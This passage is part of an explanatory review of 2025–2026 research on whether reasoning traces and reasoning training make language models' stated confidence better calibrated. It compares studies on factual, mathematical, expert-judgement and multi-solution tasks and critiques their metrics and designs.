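AUROC was higher for the reasoning model in all eight comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.15. But R1-Distill-Qwen's large ECE advantage on TriviaQA almost vanished, and on NonambigQA three of the four reasoning models had a higher ECE than their counterparts, though not always by much. How well the stated confidence level matches accuracy therefore depends heavily on the scale the prompt offers. The reasoning models' confidence still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably after the scale changed, and a developer can correct the level afterwards using questions with known answers.

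With the ten phrases, however, R1-Distill-Qwen ranked its answers only slightly better than Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.782 against 0.769. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, each model's AUROC varied by about 0.02, more than that gap. When they sampled R1-Distill-Qwen's tokens at its recommended temperature of 0.6 instead of always taking the most probable token, its AUROC averaged 0.767, no better than Qwen2.5's. Its ECE was still lower, at 0.070 against 0.129. For this pair, the improvement was mainly in calibration with phrases and in discrimination with numbers.

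### Which parts of the trace help

Yoon and colleagues tracked confidence over the course of each trace by cutting it after 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of its tokens. At each cut, they ended the reasoning and had the model give an answer and a confidence. They used only the factual questions, where accuracy changes relatively little when a trace stops early. That partly avoids the problem with Jurayj and colleagues' mathematics test, in which low confidence might only have been a sign of unfinished calculations.

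All the reasoning models' stated confidence tended to improve as the trace continued. On TriviaQA, GLM-Z1's ECE fell by about 0.016 per tenth of the trace and its AUROC rose by about 0.026. Its accuracy also rose by 0.9 percentage points per tenth, which could account for roughly half the fall in ECE. Rising accuracy could explain less of the fall for EXAONE-Deep on NonambigQA, where ECE fell just as fast but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points per tenth. Qwen3 improved more slowly, and the trend in its ECE on TriviaQA was not statistically significant.

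The ordinary models did not improve this way. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best before they wrote any reasoning and worse by the end. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that step-by-step prompts often worsen a model's rating of its own answer. It also suggests that the content of the reasoning matters as well as its presence.

The researchers then removed different kinds of content from R1-Distill-Qwen's traces and had the model answer again from what was left. In one version, they deleted the final assessment of confidence. In another, GPT-4.1 also removed or paraphrased epistemic markers (hedging phrases such as "I think" and "maybe"). In a third, GPT-4.1 instead removed the non-linear reasoning (alternatives, corrections and backtracking) and kept only the passages that directly supported the final answer.

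| What the model had before answering | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact trace | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No epistemic markers | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No non-linear reasoning | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

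Accuracy stayed between 70% and 73% on TriviaQA and between 46% and 50% on NonambigQA, so the differences in ECE come almost entirely from stated confidence. Deleting the part of the reasoning where the model assesses its confidence barely hurt calibration, so exploring the question seems to matter more than explicitly reflecting on how sure it is.

Removing the non-linear reasoning hurt calibration most, and on TriviaQA it made ECE slightly worse than with no trace. Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives and refining the answer are the main source of the improvement.

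The evidence that non-linear reasoning explains the improvement is stronger for calibration than for discrimination. GPT-4.1 received only the part of the trace before the confidence assessment, so its edits should be compared with the second row of the table. Removing non-linear reasoning lowered AUROC from 0.763 to 0.734 on TriviaQA but raised it from 0.718 to 0.728 on NonambigQA. When the trace contained only a linear series of supporting steps, the model's confidence still ranked answers better than it did with no trace, but the model was far too confident.

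The edit also made the trace one-sided. If a trace considers Denmark, Sweden and Norway before settling on Denmark, the edited version keeps only the case for Denmark. Anyone reading only the supporting evidence would probably become more confident. The experiment therefore shows that stated confidence responds to the alternatives in the text, but not whether searching for them gave the model better access to the information it has learned.

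Removing the epistemic markers worsened ECE but improved AUROC. On TriviaQA, the model now stated either 95% or 65% almost every time. Answers at 95% were generally right and answers at 65% generally wrong, so the stated confidence was too high but separated right answers from wrong ones well. Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to the model's use of only two levels. But using fewer levels doesn't raise AUROC by itself, so either the edited traces led the model to sort its answers better, or the finer distinctions it made before were misleading.

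GPT-4.1, which edited the traces, may also have contributed. In one published example, about Denmark's Order of the Elephant, the original model wrote that it did not recall an order of that name in Sweden or Norway. GPT-4.1 changed this to a flat statement that those countries have no such order. An editor that can answer many of the questions correctly might phrase true claims more firmly than false ones. The researchers inspected 100 edited traces and found that 91 had lost their hedges and were otherwise faithful to the original, but such an inspection could miss small shifts in firmness.

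### Teaching ordinary models to explore

Yoon and colleagues call the combination of exploring, checking and backtracking "slow thinking". If slow thinking causes the improvement, ordinary models should benefit from it too. To test this, they had three ordinary models reason in the same way, using a prompt with three example traces from R1-Distill-Qwen. The examples came from TriviaQA questions that were not used in the test.

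GLM-4 improved most. Its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while accuracy went from 78.3% to 80.0%. ECE, Brier score and AUROC improved for all three models on both factual datasets. The researchers say this shows that slow thinking alone caused the gains.

That claim is a little too strong. The figures before the change match those from a two-turn prompt, in which the model answers first and then rates its confidence in a second message. GLM-4 and Qwen2.5 both did worse with that prompt than with the standard one. Compared with the standard prompt, GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.084 rather than 0.150, and Qwen2.5's AUROC on NonambigQA got worse, dropping from 0.720 to 0.696. The other 17 comparisons still improved.

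The examples might also help simply because they are solved examples. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that including a few solved examples in the prompt improved the calibration of token probabilities, without any slow thinking. A fairer control would be three examples of ordinary step-by-step reasoning on the same questions. Even so, the models' weights did not change, so the test supports the view that changing the written reasoning can improve stated confidence without further training.

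Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to the end of finished traces to make the reasoning models continue, but calibration did not reliably improve. They inferred that the quality of the reasoning matters more than its length. Other researchers found that longer reasoning can make stated confidence worse. The advantage of reasoning models over their non-reasoning counterparts was greater in larger models.

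### Semantic entropy as a comparison

*Read Your Own Mind*, also from May 2025, examined two possible explanations for where a model's stated confidence comes from. The model may have an internal sense of its uncertainty that it can report directly. Or it may be able to give a reliable number only after writing out some of the answers it might give, which the researchers call self-sampling.

As a benchmark for stated confidence, they used semantic entropy, following a 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues. The method works by asking the same question several times and measuring how much the meaning of the answers varies. In this study the model answered each question ten times without a trace, at a temperature of 1.0 so that the answers could differ. GPT-4o-mini then grouped the answers that meant the same thing. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, semantic entropy is

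H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Zero means that all ten answers agree, and higher values mean more uncertainty. The largest group supplies the final answer.

In ten runs on the question about the third president, eight end in Jefferson, one in Adams and one in Monroe. "Jefferson" and "Thomas Jefferson" count as the same answer, so the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.92 bits. Agreement on the most common answer is 0.8. Entropy also depends on how the other answers are spread. If only five runs give Jefferson, agreement is 0.5 whether the other five all give Adams or each name a different president, but entropy is 1 bit in the first case and 2.16 bits in the second.

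Semantic entropy has an advantage over confidence stated right after a short answer, because it samples ten answers and so uses about ten times as many tokens. The researchers suspected that this extra computation, more than the entropy formula, made the method work. To test this, they had the model reason for a similar number of tokens before stating its confidence.

### Confidence at growing thinking budgets

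The researchers tested DeepSeek R1-32B, which Yoon and colleagues call R1-Distill-Qwen, on 270 open-ended questions from five datasets. The questions from GSM8K (school mathematics) and AIME 2024 required calculation, while those from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and MMLU were mostly factual. The researchers removed the answer options from the MMLU questions. They prompted the model to give a confidence from 0% to 100% and to keep re-evaluating that confidence as it reasoned.

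They controlled the length of the trace as Jurayj and colleagues had, by cutting it off at the budget or adding "Wait". In one published example, the model was asked where the Fitzwilliam Museum is. It suggested Cambridge, considered Oxford, rejected it because Oxford's museum is the Ashmolean, and had begun to double-check when the budget ran out. It then answered Cambridge with 95% confidence.

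With no reasoning trace, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 across all questions, barely above chance. A reasoning budget of 100 to 500 tokens raised the AUROC to 0.80 and accuracy from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed near 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones. Confidence in wrong answers was still far too high, but the gap was now large enough to help distinguish them from right ones.

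The next table compares the methods at a similar cost. The short traces come from the budget closest to what semantic entropy used.

| Questions | Method | Average tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Stated confidence, no trace | 15 | 39% | 0.56 |
| All | Stated confidence, short trace | 223 | 55% | 0.72 |
| All | Semantic entropy | 218 | 37% | 0.88 |
| Factual | Stated confidence, no trace | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
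| Factual | Stated confidence, short trace | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Factual | Semantic entropy | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |
| Mathematical | Stated confidence, no trace | 15 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematical | Stated confidence, short trace | 222 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Mathematical | Semantic entropy | 241 | 25% | 0.86 |

The clearest evidence comes from the factual questions, where accuracy hardly changed with a short trace but AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.84. Most of that improvement must therefore come from a better confidence signal.

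On mathematics, a short trace raised accuracy from 25% to 56%, but stated confidence remained well behind semantic entropy and came close only at about 3,500 tokens. However, the two methods were applied to different sets of answers. Semantic entropy was measured on answers given without a trace, when the model could solve only the easiest quarter of the problems. Repeated answers plausibly agreed on those and scattered on the rest, and telling easy problems from ones the model can't solve is simpler than finding a mistake in a long calculation. A user would also have to weigh semantic entropy's better warnings against the lower accuracy of answering without a trace.

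These results fit Yoon and colleagues' finding that adding "Wait" didn't reliably help. *Read Your Own Mind* started with no trace, and much of the gain came within the first 500 tokens. Yoon and colleagues instead extended traces the model had already finished, when it may have had few new alternatives to consider.

The exact figures are uncertain because the test had only 270 questions. Repeating the runs changed AUROC very little in most cases, but using different questions could also change it. A standard approximation gives a margin of error of about 0.05 either way for an AUROC of 0.80, and the margins are wider for factual or mathematical questions alone.

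### Reading confidence from the trace alone

If the model gets its confidence from the text of the trace, someone else reading the trace should be able to reach a similar estimate. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini read the full trace of about 3,400 tokens and list the candidate answers. They then turned these into lettered options and asked GPT-4o-mini to predict which one DeepSeek would give as its final answer. They calculated the entropy of the probabilities it assigned to the letters. Low entropy, with nearly all the probability on one letter, indicated that GPT-4o-mini found little uncertainty in the trace.

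When the reader saw none of the trace, the reader's entropy had little correlation with DeepSeek's stated confidence. As the reader saw more, the correlation grew and both signals became better at detecting wrong answers. With the full trace, AUROC was 0.851 for DeepSeek's stated confidence and 0.841 for the reader's entropy. The researchers concluded that DeepSeek cannot directly access its uncertainty and must write to reveal it.

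The list of answer options may have unintentionally inflated the reader's AUROC throughout. The instructions for the list told GPT-4o-mini to include both the correct answer and DeepSeek's final answer, without duplicates. These were a single option when DeepSeek was right but two when it was wrong, even if the correct answer never appeared in the trace. An extra plausible option tends to raise entropy, so the list itself could help reveal mistakes. This doesn't explain why the reader improved as it saw more of the trace, because the list for each question stayed the same.

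The two signals differed despite their similar AUROC values. The rank correlation between them was 0.57 in absolute value, so each accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other's rankings. DeepSeek and the reader could be detecting many different mistakes. DeepSeek's number may reflect useful information or noise that is missing from the reader's estimate.

A reader's success shows that the trace contains enough information to produce a good estimate. It doesn't rule out an internal sense of uncertainty, because the model could have had the same information internally and written it down.

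Some information about correctness appears to exist before the trace. DeepSeek's stated confidence without a trace had an AUROC of 0.66 on the factual questions, and Yoon and colleagues measured 0.689 for the same model on TriviaQA. Kadavath and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict correctness from the question alone, which suggests that a model's internal activations can contain this information. A model without that training may be poor at turning the information into a number.

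Both May preprints are consistent with a narrower conclusion, that much of the information that makes stated confidence useful after reasoning is visible in the trace, including which alternatives came up and how the model dealt with them. On this view, the model judges its answer partly as an outside reader would. It can lower its confidence if the trace contains a serious alternative, but it has much less information to use if the right answer never comes up. This may have happened with Cheng and colleagues' question about Walter Matthau's first film, where the model became certain of a wrong title after reasoning.

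## April 2025 to June 2026: longer reasoning can make stated confidence worse

In the May 2025 preprints, reasoning most clearly made stated confidence more reliable on factual questions that the models answered correctly about half the time or more. Researchers who used harder questions, or gave models more time on questions they kept getting wrong, reported that reasoning could make stated confidence less reliable. But they used "overconfidence" for several different quantities, and some of their findings conflict with the favourable results less than their papers' titles suggest.

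A simple inequality helps when comparing them. If a model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, the gaps partly cancel out in the overall difference between average confidence and accuracy, but not in ECE. Therefore

|average confidence − accuracy| ≤ ECE

and the two sides are equal if the model is overconfident in every bin.

### Reasoning training on a shared base

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models that share a base but differ in their later training. They compared three models at each of two sizes, 14 and 32 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-Instruct, an ordinary assistant; R1-Distill-Qwen, which DeepSeek trained to imitate a reasoning model's long traces; and a version of R1-Distill-Qwen that other developers trained further with reinforcement learning. This third model was DeepCoder (trained on programming) at 14 billion parameters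 and Skywork-OR1 (trained on mathematics) at 32 billion. They also compared DeepSeek's much larger V3 and R1, although R1 isn't simply V3 with more training.

The mathematics questions were the 60 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, each run five times. The factual questions came from SimpleQA and FreshQA. Every model was prompted to reason step by step and then give a confidence from 0% to 100%, so the study compares kinds of training, not answers given with and without reasoning.

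| Model | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | AIME AUROC | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC | FreshQA ECE | FreshQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 11.3% | 0.760 | 0.670 | 0.625 | 0.622 | 0.436 | 0.726 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.7% | 0.342 | 0.847 | 0.719 | 0.613 | 0.523 | 0.754 |
| DeepCoder-14B | 57.7% | 0.222 | 0.873 | 0.705 | 0.632 | 0.514 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 0.623 | 0.615 | 0.438 | 0.732 |
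| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 0.702 | 0.611 | 0.483 | 0.769 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 0.624 | 0.615 | 0.442 | 0.789 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.0% | 0.570 | 0.798 | 0.515 | 0.695 | 0.356 | 0.740 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0% | 0.136 | 0.942 | 0.324 | 0.705 | 0.299 | 0.767 |

On mathematics, reasoning training improved both calibration and discrimination, though much of the improvement in ECE came from higher accuracy. If the 32B models were overconfident in every bin, average confidence was about 0.85 for Qwen2.5 and 0.90 for R1-Distill-Qwen, so the reasoning model was slightly more confident but solved far more problems. In Skywork-OR1, by contrast, the confidence itself improved. It solved fewer problems than R1-Distill-Qwen, which is surprising for a model trained further on mathematics, but its average confidence was at most 0.70 and its AUROC was much higher.

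On the factual questions, R1-Distill-Qwen had a higher ECE than Qwen2.5 at both sizes. Reinforcement learning reversed some of the increase at 14B and nearly all of it at 32B. The ranking of answers by confidence hardly changed on SimpleQA and improved slightly on FreshQA, so the smaller reasoning models had become more overconfident, but their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no worse than before.

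The reasoning models also rarely declined to answer. Across both factual datasets, Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 questions unattempted, compared with 76 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 63 for Skywork-OR1. Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only on attempted questions, so Qwen2.5's score may exclude the answers it was least sure of. They therefore also calculated ECE on only the questions that every model of a given size had attempted. At 32B, it was 0.591 for Qwen2.5, 0.640 for R1-Distill-Qwen and 0.600 for Skywork-OR1. The rise was larger at 14B, from 0.598 for Qwen2.5 to 0.692 for R1-Distill-Qwen.

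The most worrying answers were to questions that only the reasoning models attempted. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 3.7% of these right with an ECE of 0.717, which implies an average confidence of about 75%. DeepSeek-R1 got 11.4% of the questions V3 had declined right, with an average confidence of roughly 48%.

Training on traces seems to make models decline less often, even if they start from an assistant that can already decline. Zeng and colleagues tested two more models of that kind, which left only 43 and 78 questions unattempted. But reasoning models don't always decline less often. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on factual questions in which OpenAI's o1 declined more often than GPT-4o and was better calibrated.

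### More effort on the same question

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four hosted reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. They asked each model to rate its confidence in its answers from 0 to 100 on five datasets. All four models had accuracy above 90% on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, the two older datasets, and below 40% on SimpleQA, whose creators kept only questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly at least once. The models usually stated more than 85% confidence, even in wrong answers.

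ECE was therefore highest where accuracy was lowest. Across the five datasets, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude, the model whose confidence adapted best to difficulty. If a model states about the same high confidence on every question, its ECE is that confidence minus its accuracy, so the correlation is close to −1.

To test the effect of longer reasoning, Mei and colleagues ran o3-mini at its low, medium and high effort settings. They estimated how many tokens each setting used and gave Claude matching thinking budgets. They did not vary effort for the other two models because their interfaces gave too little control.

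Averaged over the two models and all datasets, more reasoning improved calibration, but the effect depended on whether accuracy also improved. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and ECE fell by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, where the models already did well, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose a little, but ECE rose much more because the extra reasoning increased the models' confidence on questions they still got wrong.

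The paper's abstract nevertheless describes reasoning models as becoming "even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". Part of the evidence is a further test on questions that a model answered wrongly at every effort level, in which ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

This test cannot measure calibration. When every answer is wrong, accuracy is zero in every bin, so "ECE" is just average confidence. A model could get a perfect score by stating 0% for all its answers, including the right ones. A perfectly calibrated model would score badly because some of the answers it correctly gives 80% confidence must be wrong.

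The score can also get worse while calibration stays perfect. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at low effort, gives each answer 60% confidence and gets 60 right. At high effort it gets the same 60 right plus another 20, and gives each answer 80% confidence. Its ECE is zero both times. But its average confidence on the 20 questions it got wrong at both effort levels has risen from 60% to 80%, so a researcher looking only at those questions would conclude that reasoning had made the model more overconfident.

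The rise still matters to someone who accepts only answers above a fixed confidence threshold, because more wrong answers may pass. But if confidence in the right answers rose just as much, the ranking is unchanged and a higher threshold solves the problem. Mei and colleagues reported no AUROC, so their results do not show whether the signal became less useful. A fairer control would keep every question on which the answer stayed the same, whether right or wrong, as Fu and colleagues did with token probabilities.

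### A second pass that criticises the trace

Mei and colleagues also tried to reduce overconfidence by having a model review the reasoning in a new session. The model read the question, the earlier reasoning and the answer, then gave a new confidence without changing the answer. One of the three prompts was neutral, and the other two told the model to find flaws. The stricter of those two also hid the original confidence.

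In one example, a model had to say what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra. The correct answer was 1969, but the model guessed 1961 with 75% confidence, partly because Serra would have been in his early twenties then. When prompted to look for flaws, it called the reasoning inexact biographical guesswork and lowered its confidence to 20%.

Averaged over o3-mini, R1 and Claude on the three harder datasets, the neutral review slightly increased ECE and both critical reviews reduced it. The benefit was largest on SimpleQA. Calibration improved for o3-mini and R1 but worsened for Claude. After review, Claude gave nearly twice as many answers a confidence between 90% and 95%.

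A chemistry question shows how a review can fail. All three models chose a wrong option with at least 90% confidence. Claude had reasoned that because the starting material had "hexahydro" in its name, the product must too. In all three reviews it repeated this rule, approved of the reasoning and raised its confidence from 90% to 95%. The critical prompts lowered o3-mini's confidence from 95% to 75% and 80%, but it mostly objected that the explanation lacked detail, which would be equally true of a brief explanation of a correct answer.

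This suggests that the average may also have improved because a prompt to find flaws lowers confidence in all answers. When a model is wrong on more than 60% of questions and usually very sure, almost any reduction in confidence improves ECE. On the easier StrategyQA, the strictest prompt made average ECE worse. Without AUROC, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from finding actual mistakes. OpenAI does not reveal o3-mini's original trace, so the review used an account of the reasoning that o3-mini wrote in its response.

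Zeng and colleagues also tried a second pass, using a neutral prompt that asked the model to reflect on its solution before rating it. On SimpleQA, this raised DeepSeek-R1's ECE from 0.324 to 0.551 but lowered that of the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B from 0.625 to 0.515. On AIME, it lowered Skywork-OR1's ECE from 0.183 to 0.076 but slightly raised DeepSeek-R1's. In both studies, reviewing an answer did not reliably improve calibration.

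Asking for alternatives before the answer may work better. When Mei and colleagues asked models for five guesses and a confidence for each, ECE fell for o3-mini, R1 and Gemini, while their accuracy barely changed. Claude again got worse, in both accuracy and calibration.

### Predicting how confident experts are

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied the thinking budget of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 0 to 24,576 tokens. This is a cleaner comparison than most of the others because the weights stayed the same and the range included a setting with no reasoning.

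Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) label many statements with the authors' level of confidence, based on the evidence and how much experts agree. The researchers removed the labels from 300 statements and had the model rate each one as low, medium, high or very high confidence. They scored the ratings from 0 to 3 and compared the model's average with the experts'. In a second test, the model sorted substances and other exposures into the categories that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) uses for the strength of evidence that something causes cancer.

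On the climate statements, the model's overestimate grew from 6% with no reasoning to 21.3% with a 384-token budget. On the IARC classifications, it grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with a 320-token budget. The paper doesn't define what these are percentages of, so their sizes are hard to interpret. In both tests, though, the model rated the evidence more highly after some reasoning.

Accuracy on the climate statements also changed, rising from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small budget, falling to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returning to 41.7% at the maximum. The early gain was ten more correct labels out of 300 and may be partly luck, since 45.0% was the best result among many budgets. On the IARC task, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as reasoning was introduced.

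In the study by Lacombe and colleagues, "overconfidence" means overestimating how confident experts are in a statement, not overestimating the chance that the model's own answer is right. Suppose the experts gave a statement low confidence. A model that answers "high" but thinks it has only a 30% chance of matching the experts has overestimated their confidence without being overconfident about its answer. The study recorded only the models' estimates of expert confidence, so it did not measure stated confidence in the sense used by Zeng or Mei and their colleagues.

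Average overestimate also differs from calibration error, because ratings that are too high and too low cancel out. A model that rated half the statements one level too high and the other half one level too low would match the experts' average exactly, despite misrating every statement.

The experiment does show that a model can rate evidence as stronger when it reasons. One plausible cause is that the model is better at writing reasons why a scientific claim might be true than at noticing that studies are missing. Allowing Gemini 2.5 Flash to search the web raised its accuracy on the climate statements to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than longer reasoning. But the label appears right after the statement in the IPCC's public reports, so the model may have found the label itself instead of evidence for judging the statement.

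### Four prompts and 47 trap questions

In June 2026, Hiremath and Hiremath proposed in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that reasoning first improves calibration and then harms it. Their explanation, which they call hypothesis lock-in, is that a model settles on an answer in its first few tokens. Every later token depends on those, so the trace accumulates support for that answer whether or not it is right. Confidence rises with this support while accuracy stays the same.

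These conclusions follow from the assumption that the first hypothesis determines whether the final answer is correct. The idea resembles Fu and colleagues' explanation for rising token probabilities. But reasoning models are trained to reconsider their first hypothesis, and the researchers acknowledge that real models can do so.

The experiment used 47 questions with tempting wrong answers. One asks how many days a frog needs to climb a 10-metre wall if it climbs three metres each day and slips back two each night. The answer is eight, because the frog reaches the top that day before it can slip back, but a hasty solver says ten. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary assistant model. Four prompts set its reasoning "budget" by telling it to answer directly, write two or three sentences, work step by step, or explore several approaches and check its work. A follow-up prompt asked for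 a confidence from 0 to 1. Each condition had three runs.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Reported ECE | Average confidence minus accuracy | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 46.1% | 0.044 | 0.493 | 0.954 |
| Light | 73.2% | 0.104 | 0.249 | 0.981 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 0.050 | 0.336 | 0.989 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 0.015 | 0.245 | 0.984 |

The reported results do not fit the proposed curve. ECE was highest with light reasoning and lowest with heavy reasoning, where the theory predicts the most harm. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge the mismatch and call the pattern partial support because ECE does not fall steadily.

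Every ECE the paper reports is smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which is impossible if both are calculated on the same answers. With no reasoning, for example, the difference is 0.493, but the paper gives an ECE of 0.044. Either at least one of the two columns is wrong, or they come from different sets of answers.

If the accuracy and confidence figures are right, the model's average stated confidence was 95% to 99% with every prompt, and all three kinds of reasoning reduced overconfidence by improving accuracy. In those figures, average confidence rose from 95.4% to 98.4%, as lock-in would predict, but accuracy rose much more, from 46% to 74%.

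The sample is also weak, because only 574 of 1,368 responses (42%) were usable trap-question answers with a readable confidence. The researchers point out that uncertain responses may be the hardest to read, which would make the model look more confident than it is. The usable questions may also differ between prompts. The researchers tested a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model only without reasoning. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence that long reasoning harms calibration.

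The paper also proposes a rule for stopping a trace when stated confidence is more than 0.10 above an independent estimate of accuracy, such as agreement among several continuations. The researchers did not test the rule, and as written it returns the inflated confidence that triggered the stop.

### Problems with many solutions

*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite effect on problems that call for a complete list. Models had to find either every valid course timetable under a set of constraints or every subset of some numbers that adds up to a target. In one problem, the numbers were 8, 14, 16, 18, 22, 25, 38, 40, 45 and 48, and the target was 62. This problem has five solutions, including 14 + 48 and 22 + 40. Recall is the share of solutions a model finds, so a model that stops after those two has a recall of 40%.

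The study compared three pairs of models, each with one model that writes a short chain of thought and one that writes a long one: Qwen3-8B with thinking off and on, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. Only the Qwen3 pair has the same weights. Each model listed its solutions and then rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Guan and colleagues calculated ECE using recall instead of accuracy.

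With short reasoning, ECE on the timetables was above 78% for every pair. Long traces reduced it by at least 18.28%. It fell to single digits for o4-mini but stayed above 56% for the open models. Recall was also higher with long traces, and stated confidence was lower. When the models wrote long traces, their confidence fell as problems became more complex, but it barely changed when they wrote short ones.

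To test the effect of reasoning length directly, the researchers ended long traces after different numbers of reflection steps. More steps led to higher recall and lower confidence. This agrees with Yoon and colleagues' finding that exploring alternatives helps a model moderate its confidence. On these problems, each new solution is also direct evidence that an earlier list was incomplete, and few factual questions provide evidence of this kind.

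The researchers scored confidence against how complete the list of solutions was, but the prompt asked for confidence "in the proposed answer", which a model could take as the chance that the solutions it listed are valid. For Qwen3-8B with thinking on, recall on the number problems was 21% and ECE was 68%, so average confidence was at most about 90%. On average, 86% of the solutions it listed were valid. If confidence was near that limit, it was far too high as an estimate of completeness but close to the share of listed solutions that were valid. This explanation fits the timetable problems less well, because only 55% of the listed solutions were valid and implied confidence was about 87%.

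Confidence in a list of solutions would be ambiguous even to a model that understood the task perfectly, because it could mean either the chance that the list is complete or the share of all solutions that the list contains. For a list known to contain half the solutions, the first number is 0% and the second is 50%.

### Comparing the designs

| Study | What changed | Questions | What confidence was compared with | Effect of more reasoning or reasoning training |
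|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Training; every model reasoned | Mathematics, science, recall | Whether the model's answer was right | ECE better on mathematics, worse on recall for most smaller models |
| Mei and colleagues, all answers | More effort against less | Science, everyday reasoning, recall | Whether the model's answer was right | ECE better on GPQA, worse on SimpleQA |
| Mei and colleagues, wrong answers only | More effort against less | Questions wrong at every effort level | Nothing, since every answer was wrong | Average confidence up |
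| Lacombe and colleagues | Reasoning off, then larger budgets | Expert judgement | Experts' confidence in a statement | Average rating up |
| Hiremath and Hiremath | Prompts for no, light, medium or heavy reasoning | Trap questions | Whether the model's answer was right | Smaller gap between confidence and accuracy; ECE figures unreliable |
| Guan and colleagues | Short reasoning against long | Finding every solution | Share of solutions found | ECE better |

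Comparing the study designs resolves several of the disagreements with the May 2025 preprints. The climate and cancer study measured a different kind of confidence. A rise in confidence measured only on wrong answers is compatible with better calibration overall, which Mei's group found on average. The trap-question study's more believable figures favour reasoning. Guan's favourable result needs the same caution, because it concerns whether a list is complete, not whether a single answer is correct.

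These papers also use "longer reasoning" in two senses. Zeng's group compared answers to different science questions and found that those with longer traces had lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, but models also write longer traces for harder questions. Mei's group raised a model's reasoning effort on the same questions, and the share of highly confident answers grew. A long trace can therefore be a sign of a doubtful answer even if making that trace longer would raise the model's confidence.

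The conflict over factual questions is the most informative because two studies tested the same pair of models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Yoon and colleagues found a much lower ECE for the reasoning model when the models stated their confidence by choosing from ten phrases, but almost no difference when the models gave a plain number, as they did in the study by Zeng's group. With plain numbers, the results on the four factual datasets follow the order of the datasets' difficulty.

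| Dataset | Accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Change in ECE from Qwen2.5 | Change in AUROC from Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (Yoon and colleagues) | about 73% | −0.011 | +0.071 |
| NonambigQA (Yoon and colleagues) | about 49% | +0.006 | +0.098 |
| FreshQA (Zeng and colleagues) | 36% | +0.045 | +0.037 |
| SimpleQA (Zeng and colleagues) | 7% | +0.079 | −0.004 |

The prompts differed between the studies, and Zeng's group left out unattempted questions, so the exact differences are only a rough guide. But the pattern suggests both papers could be right. For this pair, reasoning training helped the model rank its answers when it knew a fair number of them. When it knew almost none, the training made it more overconfident without improving the ranking.

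*Read Your Own Mind* is harder to reconcile with the SimpleQA result. It found that a short trace raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 on factual questions, some of them from SimpleQA. But its baseline was no reasoning, whereas Zeng's ordinary models reasoned step by step, so the first few hundred tokens may provide a benefit that both of Zeng's models already had. It also pooled SimpleQA with easier datasets. A model can get a high AUROC on such a mixture by giving lower confidence on SimpleQA questions than on the easier ones, even if it can't tell which of its SimpleQA answers are right.

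The remaining result is that overconfidence increased on hard recall questions, both with reasoning training and with more reasoning effort from the same model. This is probably because a reasoning trace can combine and check facts the model has learned but can't supply a missing one. If the right date or name never comes up, further reasoning mostly adds plausible detail to a guess.

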